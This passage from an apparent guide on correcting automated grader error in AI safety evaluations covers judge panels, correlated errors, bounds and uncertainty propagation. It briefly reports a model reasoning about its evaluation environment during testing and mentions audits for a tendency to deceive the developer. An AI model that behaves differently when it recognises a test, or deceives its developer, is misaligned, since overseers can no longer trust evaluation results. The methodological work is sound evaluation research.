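Dorner and colleagues calculated gains from real data, using MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MT-Bench, on which experts compare chatbots' answers. Most gains were below a factor of two, and the best possible gain exceeded that only when the strongest models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts increased the gain slightly. In the earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues reviewed, the gain in effective sample size rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%.

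von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, report a case where thousands of grader labels added very little. They evaluated a system that looks up documents before answering a question, starting from 200 answers with trusted labels. GPT-4o-mini then graded up to 5,000 more. The 95% interval for the share of correct answers narrowed from 12.5 points to 11.8 with the first 500 grader labels, and to 11.5 with all 5,000. The average error stayed at 2.3 points.

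The grader accepted 88% of the correct answers but also 43% of the wrong ones. About 30% of the answers were correct, so ρ² is 0.17 and the limit is 1.2. The predicted interval with 5,000 grader labels is therefore 11.4 points, almost exactly what von Däniken and colleagues found. A tester can do the same calculation after a small pilot, before paying for the rest of the grading.

### Stratified and Bayesian versions

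A single weight works poorly if the grader is reliable on some responses but not on others. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) divide the responses into groups, estimate each group separately with its own λ, and average the results in proportion to group size. This helps most when the grader is too strict in one group and too lenient in another, or much noisier in one. If people label each group in proportion to its size, the stratified estimate is never less precise than the ordinary one in large samples.

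Fisch and colleagues stratified examples into ten groups by the grader's score and tested the method on document summaries, answers with supporting sources, and galaxy images. At best, stratifying increased the reduction in interval width, relative to human labels alone, from 10% to 20% on the summaries, from 20% to 30% on the answers, and from 25% to 35% on the galaxies. They also report that 300 human labels on the summaries gave the same precision with this method as about 600 used alone. An interval 20% narrower corresponds to only about 470 labels, so 600 looks optimistic.

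Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a simpler formula for graders that only answer yes or no:

rate = flagged share × precision + unflagged share × harmful share of the unflagged

They call it a chain-rule estimate. In the toothache example, 11 of the 27 flagged responses and 1 of the 273 unflagged ones were harmful, so the estimated harmful rate is 0.08 × 11/27 + 0.92 × 1/273, or 3.6%. The first term multiplies the flagged share by the grader's precision, and the second adds the harmful responses that the grader missed. Responses for which the tester can't parse the grader's answer can form a third group.

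The interval is the Bayesian part. The tester starts with a weak assumption about each of the three proportions, updates it with the counts, and draws 10,000 plausible values for each. Putting each set of values into the formula gives 10,000 possible rates, and the middle 95% form the interval. This interval suits rare harms better than the usual normal approximation because it can't extend below zero and doesn't shrink to zero width when a count is zero.

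Hofer and colleagues tested the chain-rule estimate on ten question-answering systems, using 300 human labels and about 3,300 Gemini Pro labels for each. The intervals were on average 19% narrower than those from human labels alone. Ordinary prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight narrowed them by 21%, so the improvement comes from the grader's labels rather than the Bayesian calculation.

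In a separate check, the researchers looked for the smallest number of human labels that would match the interval from the full human-labelled set. The average was 161.5 labels instead of 296.3, or 45% fewer, and individual systems needed between 129 and 241. A reduction of about a third is safer to plan with, because intervals 19% narrower imply only that much, and searching for the smallest sample that worked probably favoured samples that did well by chance.

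Hofer and colleagues also found that, with fewer than about 100 to 150 human labels, dividing the data into five groups gave wider intervals than leaving it undivided. When they let a program choose both the number of groups and their boundaries from the labelled data, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 86% to 92% of the time. A tester should therefore define a few groups before seeing the human labels.

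### What each method assumes

Every method assumes that something estimated from the human-labelled responses also holds for the rest, and Lee and colleagues list what that is for each method. The table applies their list to the earlier validation sample of 300 responses, a third of them harmful, and the 2,000 responses, 8% of which the grader flagged. The last column gives the standard error if the 300 were instead a random sample with 3.5% harmful.

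| Method | What must stay the same | Rate, using the sample that is a third harmful | Standard error, using a random sample |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels alone | Base rate | 33.3% | 1.07 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | Average gap between human and grader labels | 8.0% | 1.42 |
| Chain rule | Precision, and harmful share of the unflagged | 11.8% | 0.90 |
| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 3.5% | 1.66 |

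With the unrepresentative sample, only Rogan-Gladen gives the right answer, assuming the grader's error rates haven't changed. The prediction-powered estimate leaves the 8% uncorrected because misses and false alarms happen to balance in that sample. Tuning the weight gives 14.6%, which is also wrong.

With a random sample of the evaluation's own responses, all four assumptions hold automatically, so the tester can choose a method by precision alone. Rogan-Gladen is the least precise, and the chain rule is as precise as the tuned version of prediction-powered inference. The random sample also protects against a change in the grader's errors, which Rogan-Gladen does not. Such a change is the greater danger when the model or the style of response is new.

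So the choice depends mainly on where the human labels come from:

- If experts can label a random sample of the current evaluation, use the tuned estimate or the chain rule. The chain rule is easier to explain and handles small counts better.
- If the only human labels come from an older set with a different share of harmful responses, use Rogan-Gladen, and only if the older responses resemble the new ones.
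- If the responses have changed as well, no formula can replace new human labels. A few dozen from the current evaluation will at least show whether the old error rates are badly wrong.

Some methods compare several graders with each other instead of using human labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes one that allows the graders' error rates to vary with item difficulty. The method still assumes that the graders' errors are independent once difficulty is accounted for, and the paper favors human-label methods where people can supply labels and independence is doubtful. Independence is doubtful in safety work because Schwinn and colleagues' graders often made the same mistakes on harmful content.

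A comparison between two models still needs a random human-labelled sample from each. Dorner and colleagues show that without these human labels, a shared grader can exactly reverse the ranking of models. Suppose several models are scored against a judge's answers to yes/no questions, and each model gets right everything the judge gets right, and more. Each extra correct answer counts against the model because the judge got that question wrong, so more accurate models score lower.

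When both systems being compared have human labels, adding grader labels can make the comparison much more sensitive. Hofer's group tested this on 59 pairs of question-answering systems in which one was known to be better. With 100 human-labelled items, a standard test detected the difference in 54% of pairs and a chain-rule test in 76%. With 200 items, the figures were 79% and 94%.

### Choosing which responses people label

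The chain rule needs only a random sample from each of the flagged and unflagged groups, so it still works when the tester labels the two groups at different rates to find more of the rare harmful responses.

Fisch and colleagues derive the best division. The number of labels in each group should be proportional to the group's share of all responses multiplied by the standard deviation, within the group, of the human label minus λ times the grader's. When the grader's label is the same throughout a group, that is just the standard deviation of the human labels. For the toothache grader:

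- Flagged: 0.08 × √(0.40 × 0.60) = 0.039
- Unflagged: 0.92 × √(0.004 × 0.996) = 0.057

Of the 300 human labels, 122 (about 41%) should go to flagged responses and 178 to unflagged ones. The standard error then falls from 0.90 to 0.60 points, about what 930 random human labels would give without a grader. That is about 3.1 times as many labels, which is more than the factor of two in Dorner's theorem, but the theorem assumes that people label a random sample.

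The 0.60 depends on knowing that 0.4% of unflagged responses are harmful, and the tester can't establish that from 178 labels. The experts would most likely find one harmful response or none. Even if they found none, 1.7% of the unflagged responses could still be harmful, which would add 1.5 points to the overall rate. The tester should calculate the interval with a method that allows for this uncertainty, such as the Bayesian one, and use any spare labels on unflagged responses.

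Fisch et al. divide the human labels among groups of responses before anyone has read a response, so they estimate each group's standard deviation from the grader's stated confidence. If that confidence is wrong, the final estimate stays unbiased, but the labels are divided inefficiently. In safety work, the likely error is labeling too few unflagged responses, because an overconfident grader, such as Said and Sani's, makes that group look almost free of harm.

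Active labelling applies the same idea to individual responses. Fisch and colleagues' method gives each response a chance of going to a person for labelling that is higher when the grader is less confident, then weights each label by the inverse of that chance. Experts who pick cases that look difficult may learn a lot about the grader, but nobody can calculate a rate from their labels because each response's chance of being picked is unknown.

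When an evaluation asks several questions about each response, people may not need to answer all of them. Von Däniken and colleagues wanted to know how often a system answered correctly when it had found the right documents and declined to answer when it hadn't. Labelling only whether it had found the documents gave 58% to 66% of the information from labelling everything, while labelling only whether the answer was correct gave 29% to 41%. But the document labels were almost useless for estimating the share of correct answers, so testers need to choose which rate to estimate before choosing which questions to ask the experts.

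The main danger in active labelling is a harmful response that the grader confidently passes. If such a response had a one-in-fifty chance of selection and an expert reads it, it counts as 50 of the 2,000 responses and raises the estimated rate by 2.5 percentage points. If experts read no such responses, the estimate is too low and the error can't be detected from the data. Giving every response at least a one-in-ten chance of selection limits the jump to half a percentage point, but requires about 184 expert labels for the unflagged toothache responses.

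## Working with graders whose error rates are poorly known

All the corrections described so far need human labels on responses like those being evaluated. A tester may have none, or only error rates that someone else measured on another model. These can be badly wrong, as the studies of the HarmBench classifier showed. The tester can still add more graders, work out which true rates are consistent with plausible error rates, or use a statistical model that includes uncertainty about the grader. Adding graders is the easiest option, but it usually helps less than it seems to.

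### Majority votes

If three graders each mislabel 20% of responses and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are, which happens on 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of responses. A majority of nine such graders would be wrong on about 2%.

Both figures assume that the graders' errors are independent given the truth. Among truly harmful responses, one grader missing a response must not change the probability that another misses it, and the same must hold for false alarms among harmless responses. Graders that are mostly right will agree often whether or not this holds, so testing the assumption requires checking how often their mistakes coincide.

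If the graders' errors do coincide, the benefit of taking a majority vote shrinks quickly. Suppose all the graders give the same verdict on 60% of responses, as if they were one grader, and judge the other 40% independently. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.6. A majority of three is wrong on 16% of responses instead of 10.4%, and a majority of nine on 13% instead of 2%.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts correlated graders into an equivalent number of independent ones. If n graders' errors have an average pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be under independence. The panel therefore carries the information of

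n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent graders. Nine graders whose errors correlate at 0.6 are worth 9/5.8, or about 1.6. However many graders the tester adds at that correlation, the figure can't exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7. (It describes how much averaging reduces noise, and doesn't predict how often the majority is right.)

In the toothache test, a single grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% reports a rate of 8% when the true rate is 3.5%. A majority vote of three such graders with independent errors would report 4.1%, which is close enough for many purposes. If the three shared a single verdict on 60% of responses and judged the rest independently, the majority would report 6.4%.

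### Inferring error rates from agreement

A majority vote gives a poor grader the same weight as a good one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a model that estimates each grader's error rates from the pattern of agreement among graders, without human labels. The procedure provisionally treats the majority label as correct and measures each grader's sensitivity and specificity against it. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each response is harmful, giving more weight to graders that appear more accurate. It repeats both steps using the new probabilities until the estimates stop changing.

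A simplified case shows why agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose each grader is equally likely to be wrong on harmful and harmless responses, with error rates e₁, e₂ and e₃. If their errors are independent, the share of responses on which the first two agree, a₁₂, satisfies 2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). The other two pairs give similar equations, and combining all three gives:

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

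If the error rates are 10%, 20% and 20%, the first grader agrees with each of the others on 74% of responses, and those two agree with each other on 68%. The formula gives 0.48 × 0.48/0.36 = 0.64, so 1 − 2e₁ is 0.8 and e₁ is 10%, the correct value. The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the error rate 90%, so the tester has to assume that the graders are usually right. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which compares measures of a panel's reliability, picks the solution that fits the majority votes.

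Now suppose the second and third graders are each still wrong on 20% of responses, but their errors correlate at 0.6. They then agree on 87% of responses instead of 68%. The same formula now gives an estimated error rate of 22% for the first grader and 7% for the other two. The most accurate grader is therefore ranked last, and most of the weight goes to the two graders that share mistakes.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that adding graders does not always fix this. They construct a three-grader example in which a method that assumes independence gives the wrong label a probability close to 1, even though it uses each grader's exact error rates. Their method adds a term for each pair of graders to account for how often the two vote together. Using labels from six models, it did better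 than the older methods on relevance, toxicity and summary quality. The fullest version has many terms to estimate, because six graders make 15 pairs and each pair gets separate terms for the two possible true labels.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that if graders' errors can depend on one another in any way, every set of votes is consistent with every base rate of harmful responses from 0% to 100%. For instance, the votes might follow the same pattern for harmful and harmless responses, and would then give no information about harm. Assuming that harmful responses get at least as many flags as harmless ones doesn't rule this out, because an equal number satisfies the assumption. No method can narrow the range from the votes alone, so the tester needs some outside information about the graders' accuracy.

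### How far language models share their errors

In recent measurements, panels of models have performed much more like one grader than like many independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied, contradicted or was neutral towards the second, and compared their answers with the majority label of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On the 319 items where all nine gave the same label, that label was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence. A tester can't find these unanimous errors by looking for disagreement within the panel.

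In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses, using RewardBench, a general benchmark for such choices, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains human judgements about safety. One panel combined five small open models with two prompts each, and another consisted of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for products sold online, reports the same measure for 21 combinations of model and prompt.

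| Source | Panel | Task | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | Sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations | Product labels | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 graders from 5 open models | RewardBench | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 frontier models | RewardBench | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 frontier models | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.60 | 1.4 |

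Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because their errors are still correlated. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that errors were more correlated between models that shared a developer or an architecture, and also between more accurate models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Part of any such correlation comes from the events themselves, since an outcome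 nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

The error correlations reported for the most accurate graders may also be too high, because a mistake in the reference label looks like an error that all the graders share. Suppose 4% of the reference labels are wrong and each grader is independently wrong on another 4% of items. The graders' apparent errors would correlate at about 0.46, even though their real errors are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the reference labels barely changed the correlation, but they report this for the open models, which were already wrong far more often. A tester who sees a high correlation among strong graders should have someone reread the items on which they all contradict the human label.

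On the safety data, the three frontier models on the panel were right on 71% of pairs on average, but their majority vote was right on 68%. Adding three Gemini models and the five open models, whose errors were less correlated with the others, raised the majority vote's accuracy to 71.3%, so eleven graders together were about as accurate as one typical frontier grader.

Weighting the votes doesn't recover much either. In Kohli's main test, the Dawid-Skene model was right on 70.7% of items, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority and about 94% predicted for independent graders. On two other sets of sentence pairs and on RewardBench, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, though a tester needs human labels to know which model is best. The panel in *SynthAVE* did beat each of its members, so a panel can be worth having, but a tester should check that it helps on labelled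 data before paying for one.

Correlation also invalidates the common significance test that counts every vote as a separate observation. Ten graders voting on 100 responses produce 1,000 votes but only 100 independent observations. When Hossain and colleagues compared preferred with rejected responses on samples of 100 pairs, this test found a significant difference in 79% of samples, while a test that counted each pair once found one in 52%. The gap varied by subject, and the two tests almost always agreed on mathematics. Counting each response once avoids the error and has no drawback.

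If all the graders err in the same direction, changing the number of votes needed for a flag can do more than adding graders. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a test at the National University of Singapore in which 14 models checked feedback on 366 faulty student programs. They accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote lowered the largest error in any model's estimated score from 17.6% to only 14.8%. Flagging an item whenever at least four of the 14 objected lowered it to 2.8%. The threshold of four suits graders that miss many faults and rarely raise false alarms. The toothache grader has the opposite problem, so a low threshold would make its overestimate worse. Choosing the threshold therefore takes some knowledge of the error rates, which the tester lacked. AICET reduced the error to 1.2% by estimating each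 grader's bias from five sets of human labels, which took about 200 hours of annotation.

### Calculating bounds

A tester who can't measure the error rates may still be able to say what range they fall in. Suppose tests of similar graders suggest a sensitivity between 70% and 95% and a specificity between 90% and 97%. The highest true rate comes from putting the lowest sensitivity and the highest specificity into the Rogan-Gladen formula:

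(0.08 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.05/0.67 = 7.5%

At the other extreme, a grader with 90% specificity would wrongly flag 10% of harmless responses. This is more than the 8% of responses flagged in total, so the lowest possible rate is zero. The toothache evaluation is therefore consistent with any true rate from 0% to about 7.5%. Allowing for the random draw of 2,000 prompts raises the upper limit to 9.2%.

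This range isn't a confidence interval, and the calculation gives no reason to think 4% is more likely than 7%. As with the corrected rate, most of the width comes from uncertainty about specificity, so a tester with a small labelling budget should use it to measure the grader's false-alarm rate.

Chen and colleagues derive bounds that need only a minimum sensitivity, a, and a minimum specificity, b. If the grader flags a share p of responses, the true rate t satisfies:

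(p + b − 1)/b ≤ t ≤ p/a

With a minimum sensitivity of 70% and a minimum specificity of 90%, the toothache range is 0% to 11.4%, wider than before because the formula allows a specificity of 100%. If we know that the grader raises false alarms on at least 3% of harmless responses, its specificity is at most 97%, and the top of the range falls to 7.5%. Evidence that a grader makes mistakes can therefore narrow the range.

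Bounds also give a safe way to use a panel of graders. Suppose three graders unanimously flag 3% of responses, and experts who read a sample of those can show that at least 80% are harmful. Then at least 2.4% of all responses are harmful, however strongly the graders' errors correlate. In a toxicity test with three models, Chen and colleagues found that tracking which grader cast which vote, rather than only the number of votes, roughly halved the range between the bounds.

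### Finding where a conclusion reverses

Readers usually want to know whether a claim such as "fewer than 5% of responses are harmful" holds. The tester can calculate the error rate at which it stops holding. Setting the true rate to a threshold T and solving the earlier equation for specificity gives:

Sp = 1 − (p − Se × T)/(1 − T)

If the specificity is higher than this, fewer of the flags are false alarms, so the claim that the true rate is below T fails.

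| Claim | Fails above this specificity, if sensitivity is 90% | If sensitivity is 70% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Below 3% | 94.5% | 93.9% |
| Below 5% | 96.3% | 95.3% |
| Below 8% | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Below 10% | Never | 98.9% |

The earlier validation sample gave a specificity of 95%, with 10 false alarms on 200 harmless responses. With three fewer false alarms, specificity would have been 96.5%, and the claim that the rate of harmful responses is below 5% would have failed. Sensitivity would have to fall below 65% to have the same effect. The claim is therefore fragile because specificity is uncertain, which more labels on harmless responses could resolve. The claim that the rate is below 10% holds for every combination of sensitivity and specificity in the assumed ranges.

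*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested a search system on rare diseases, and an unknown part of the system's apparent accuracy came from leaked answers. Accuracy was 5.2% under a strict treatment of the leak and 24.4% under a lenient one. The paper presents this as a sensitivity range and explicitly not as a confidence interval. The claim that no language model beat the search system held under the lenient treatment, but the strongest model beat it under the strict one.

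When comparing two models, it helps to know how much the grader's specificity would have to differ between them to explain the whole gap in their reported harm rates. When harm is rare, that difference is about the same size as the gap. If the grader reports harm in 8% of one model's responses and 11% of another's, a specificity about three points lower on the second model's responses would produce the gap even if the two models were equally harmful. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between specificities of 95% and 92%, evaluators need about 1,050 human-labelled harmless responses from each model. Few evaluations have that many, so a three-point gap from an automated grader is weak evidence unless people have also read the flagged responses.

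### Constrained maximum likelihood

A tester who relies only on bounds leaves any human labels unused. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines bounds with human labels. Its method looks for the true rate, sensitivity and specificity that together make all the observed labels most probable, while keeping the error rates within set limits.

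The log-likelihood has six terms. Four cover the responses that both people and the grader have labelled, and two cover those that only the grader has labelled:

n₁₁ log(t × Se) + n₁₀ log(t × (1 − Se)) + n₀₁ log((1 − t)(1 − Sp)) + n₀₀ log((1 − t) × Sp) + N₁ log q + N₀ log(1 − q)

The first subscript is the human label and the second is the grader's, where 1 means harmful. N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged responses that no person has read. The expected fraction of responses that the grader flags is q = Se × t + (1 − Sp)(1 − t).

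The limits on the grader's error rates can come from outside knowledge, but Shen and colleagues calculate them from the human-labelled responses. They start by treating every error rate as equally likely, update on the counts from those responses, and use the middle 75% of the resulting distribution as the limits. The limits narrow as more responses are labelled. Narrower limits make the estimate less noisy but bias it if the true error rates lie outside them.

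In the random sample of 300 toothache responses, experts judged 12 harmful. The grader caught 11 of them and raised 16 false alarms. The 75% limits are about 75% to 95% for sensitivity and 92.5% to 95.7% for specificity. Without the limits, the most likely values are a true rate of 3.6%, a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 95%. Those error rates fall inside the limits, so the limits don't change the result here. They change it only when the large grader-labelled set would otherwise move the estimated error rates too far from those in the human-labelled sample.

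Shen and colleagues tested the method against prediction-powered inference and similar estimators. One test estimated how often a small model misclassified toxic comments. The other estimated the share of unsafe responses from Alpaca-7B, with Llama 3.3 70B as the grader and human labels from SafeRLHF. In both tests, the constraint lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, equivalent to having roughly 10% more human labels. A version that groups responses by the grader's confidence lowered it by up to about 23% on the comments and 30% on SafeRLHF, equivalent to roughly 30% and 43% more labels. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

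That saving is useful but modest, and it may not carry over to rare harms. The paper's simulations used failure rates of 40% to 60%, and Shen and colleagues warn that the estimates become weak when the human sample contains few examples of one class. They show that when failures are rare, most of the bias comes from a mistaken limit on the false-positive rate. At a true failure rate of 3.5%, a one-point error in that limit biases the result about 28 times as much as a one-point error in sensitivity. They also acknowledge that their proofs do not cover using the same human labels both to set the limits and to estimate the failure rate.

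Without human labels, the method can't distinguish between the candidates. If the limits are the ranges from the previous example, every true rate from 0% to 7.5% fits the 160 flags equally well.

### Modelling the grader's behaviour

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) take a broader approach in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems. They treat each label as the outcome of several influences, including the quality of the model under test, and estimate all the influences together. They use a Bayesian generalised linear model, which adds up the influences on a continuous scale, converts the total into the probability of each label, and gives every influence a range of plausible values instead of a single estimate.

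Most of their examples use scores from 1 to 10. For a yes/no flag, a model of the same kind would be:

log-odds of a flag = β₀ + grader + model + item + (grader × model) + b × length

The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). Each term has a direct reading:

| Term | What a positive value means |
|---|---|
| Grader | This grader flags more than the average grader |
| Model | Responses from this model get more flags, whoever grades them |
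| Item | This prompt tends to produce flagged responses |
| Grader × model | This grader is stricter on this model than its general strictness explains |
| Length | Longer responses get more flags |

If experts flag 4% of the toothache responses and the grader flags 8%, the difference between their grader terms is about 0.74, so the grader's odds of flagging are 2.1 times the experts'. The grader × model term shows differential error.

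Dubois and colleagues work through five questions with simulated data. The automated grader gave lower scores than the human one. Adding a second model under test showed that the grader could be too strict and still rank the two models correctly. When two automated graders came from different developers, each tended to favour its own developer's model, but the ranges overlapped, so the result was inconclusive. The automated grader also preferred longer answers. Because the data were simulated, these results show how to interpret the statistical model, not how real graders behave.

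A negative score on a standard agreement statistic does not necessarily mean that an automated grader is useless. In one example, the statistic came out below zero because the human graders gave higher scores throughout, and agreement rose substantially once that constant difference was removed. A tester could correct such a grader by adjusting for its strictness, but the same adjustment would not help a grader that disagreed at random.

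For harm labels, the grader term alone can also make a poor grader look as good as the experts. A grader that flags 4% of responses at random has the same grader term as experts who also flag 4%. The tester needs to let the grader's behaviour vary with the expert's label, which means estimating sensitivity and specificity separately, or at least let it vary with the item.

### How a prior for untested conditions widens the interval

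A Bayesian model needs a prior for every term, meaning a range of values considered plausible before seeing the data. If nobody has tested a condition, no data can narrow its prior, so the prior carries over unchanged into the result.

Suppose the toothache tester measured a specificity of 95% on ordinary responses and now wants to grade stories. On the log-odds scale, that specificity is 2.94, with a standard error of 0.32. If specificity on this scale varies between styles with a standard deviation of s, the uncertainty for an untested style is √(0.32² + s²). The table shows how this uncertainty affects the corrected rate if the grader flags 8% of the stories and its sensitivity is 90%.

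| Assumed variation between styles (s) | 95% range for specificity | Corrected rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 91% to 97% | 0% to 6.1% |
| 0.5 | 86% to 98% | 0% to 7.2% |
| 1 | 71% to 99% | 0% to 8.2% |

The first row represents ordinary practice, since applying a measured error rate to a new style assumes that style makes no difference. The second row is more realistic. When Eiras and colleagues rewrote responses as stories, the false-alarm rates of their four graders moved by 0.5 to 1 in log-odds, some up and some down, which suggests an s of roughly 0.5. The samples were small, so some of that movement was probably chance. The third row uses the standard deviation that Dubois and colleagues set as the default prior for their grader × model terms.

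The range for the corrected rate widens less than the range for specificity because the observed flag rate rules out some values of specificity. A specificity of 71% would have produced a flag rate far above 8%. The flag rate doesn't limit sensitivity in the same way, and if the grader can miss a third of the harmful stories, as the HarmBench classifier did, uncertainty about sensitivity would further raise the upper end of the corrected range.

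### Whether bounds and priors are too subjective

The tester has to choose the 70%, the 97% and the 0.5, and another tester might choose differently. A developer could also pick ranges that make its model look safe, and the resulting interval would look more scientific than the guess behind it. Reporting the raw 8% at least avoids these choices.

The raw rate is correct only if the grader makes no errors or its misses and false alarms happen to cancel. Either assumption is stronger than assuming a range for the error rates. In the toothache example, both also conflict with the evidence. If the sensitivity is at least 70% and the specificity at most 97%, the true rate is at most 7.5%, so anyone who accepts those ranges can't consistently report 8% as the best estimate. Any estimate needs some assumption about accuracy, because Chen and colleagues show that votes alone are consistent with every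 rate.

The worry about convenient ranges is still reasonable, but the tester can address it by fixing the ranges before seeing the flagged rate, taking them from published tests on both the most and least similar material, and publishing the reversal point beside the result. A reader who thinks the specificity is above 97% can then see from the table that "below 5%" already fails at 96.3%, and that "below 8%" holds up to 99.1% if the grader catches 90% of harmful responses.

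## Moving from graded results to a claim about the model

After experts read all 160 flags, the toothache tester had a corrected rate of 3.6%. That figure describes how one model answered 2,000 test prompts. It doesn't measure what a developer deciding whether to release the model wants to know, such as how many people will take too much paracetamol because of the model.

### The steps from a label to a risk

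Getting from one to the other takes several steps, each with its own uncertainty. The last two figures in the table are invented.

| Step | Claim in the toothache example | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Label | This response gives a dose above the licensed maximum | The grader or the expert misreads it |
| Rate on the test | The model does this on 3.6% of test prompts | Grader error, and luck in the draw of prompts |
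| Behaviour in use | The model does this in 1.8% of real conversations about toothache | Real users ask differently, and the model may answer differently |
| Risk | About 18 people a month take an overdose as a result | Nobody knows how many people follow the advice |

More labels and better corrections only help with the first two steps. The third depends on how well the test resembles real use. Real users mention other medicines, ask follow-up questions or want a dose for a child. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, observed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment during testing. This makes it harder to assume that the model behaved as it would have elsewhere, though it doesn't show that the model behaved better.

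Capability tests have a similar gap. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out that most benchmarks use self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to check. Much real work depends on other people, has goals that change along the way, and produces results whose quality people dispute.

The fourth step depends on facts outside the model. The same 1.8% is a larger risk if the product has more users and a smaller one if most people check the packet.

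### Carrying the uncertainty through by simulation

A tester can combine these uncertainties by simulation, as in the Bayesian version of the chain-rule estimate, drawing one plausible value for every uncertain quantity in each round. For the toothache example, a round would go as follows:

1. Draw a sensitivity from the values consistent with 90 catches in 100, and a confirmed rate from those consistent with 64 harmful flags in 2,000 responses. (The usual choice for an unknown proportion is a beta distribution, here with parameters 91 and 11 for the sensitivity and 65 and 1,937 for the rate.) Divide the confirmed rate by the sensitivity to get the rate on the test.
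2. Draw a transfer ratio, which is the rate in use divided by the rate on the test. Suppose the tester's central guess is 0.5, with a 95% chance that it lies between 0.1 and 2.5.
3. Draw the share of harmful answers that lead to an overdose, with a central guess of 1 in 1,000 and a 95% range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.
4. Multiply the three together, then by the number of toothache conversations, say a million a month.

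If the second and third quantities follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, 10,000 rounds give a central estimate of 18 overdoses a month, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 300.

| Source of uncertainty | Share of the variance, on a log scale |
|---|---:|
| Rate on the test | Under 1% |
| Transfer from test to use | 33% |
| Share of harmful answers that lead to an overdose | 67% |

Even a perfect grader would barely change this interval. The tester could change it much more by having experts label a random sample of real conversations, if the privacy rules allow it, because that measures behaviour in use directly, without the transfer ratio.

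If the simulation stops early, after the second step, the rate of harmful answers in real conversations ranges from 0.4% to 9.2%. The claim that the model gives a harmful answer less than 5% of the time is over 99% certain for the test prompts but only about 89% certain for real conversations.

Most of the inputs to this calculation are guesses, and running 10,000 rounds doesn't make them more accurate. The simulation shows what the guesses imply and which of them affects the result most. It also assumes that the inputs are unrelated. If the model makes more mistakes with confused users, who are also the most likely to follow bad advice, the true number of overdoses is higher than the simulated one.

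### Errors that several tests share

Suppose the developer runs ten such tests, each covering a different common medicine with 2,000 prompts. The same grader flags 8% of responses in every test, and nobody reads the flagged responses. The tester corrects all ten rates using the grader's 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, both estimated from the same validation sample of 300, and gets 3.5% each time. The tester then needs to know how uncertain the average of the ten corrected rates is.

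The simulation should draw one specificity and one sensitivity per round and use them for all ten tests, because there is only one grader and one validation sample. If the true specificity is 93%, it is 93% in all ten tests, and every corrected rate is too high. With these shared draws, the interval for the average is 0.1% to 7.0%. If the simulation instead draws a new specificity for each test, high and low draws largely cancel, and the interval narrows to 2.4% to 4.7%. The claim that harm averages below 5% then looks 99% certain, although it is only about 80% certain with shared draws.

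In a comparison of two models, drawing the grader's error rates separately for each model has the opposite effect. If the grader has the same error rates on both, errors in estimating those rates largely cancel in the difference between the models, so separate draws make the difference look less certain than it is. If the error rates may differ, the simulation should draw a shared part once and a smaller separate part for each model. The transfer ratio needs the same treatment, because whatever makes one medicine test unlike real use probably affects the other nine.

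### What a clean result is worth

In some evaluations, a human or automated auditor looks for a serious flaw, such as a tendency to deceive the developer, and reports whether they found one instead of reporting a rate. When the auditor finds nothing, the value of that report depends on how often the audit would have found a flaw if there had been one.

A likelihood ratio expresses this. It is the probability of the finding if the model has the flaw divided by the probability of the same finding if it doesn't. Multiplying the odds of a flaw before the audit by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. For a clean audit:

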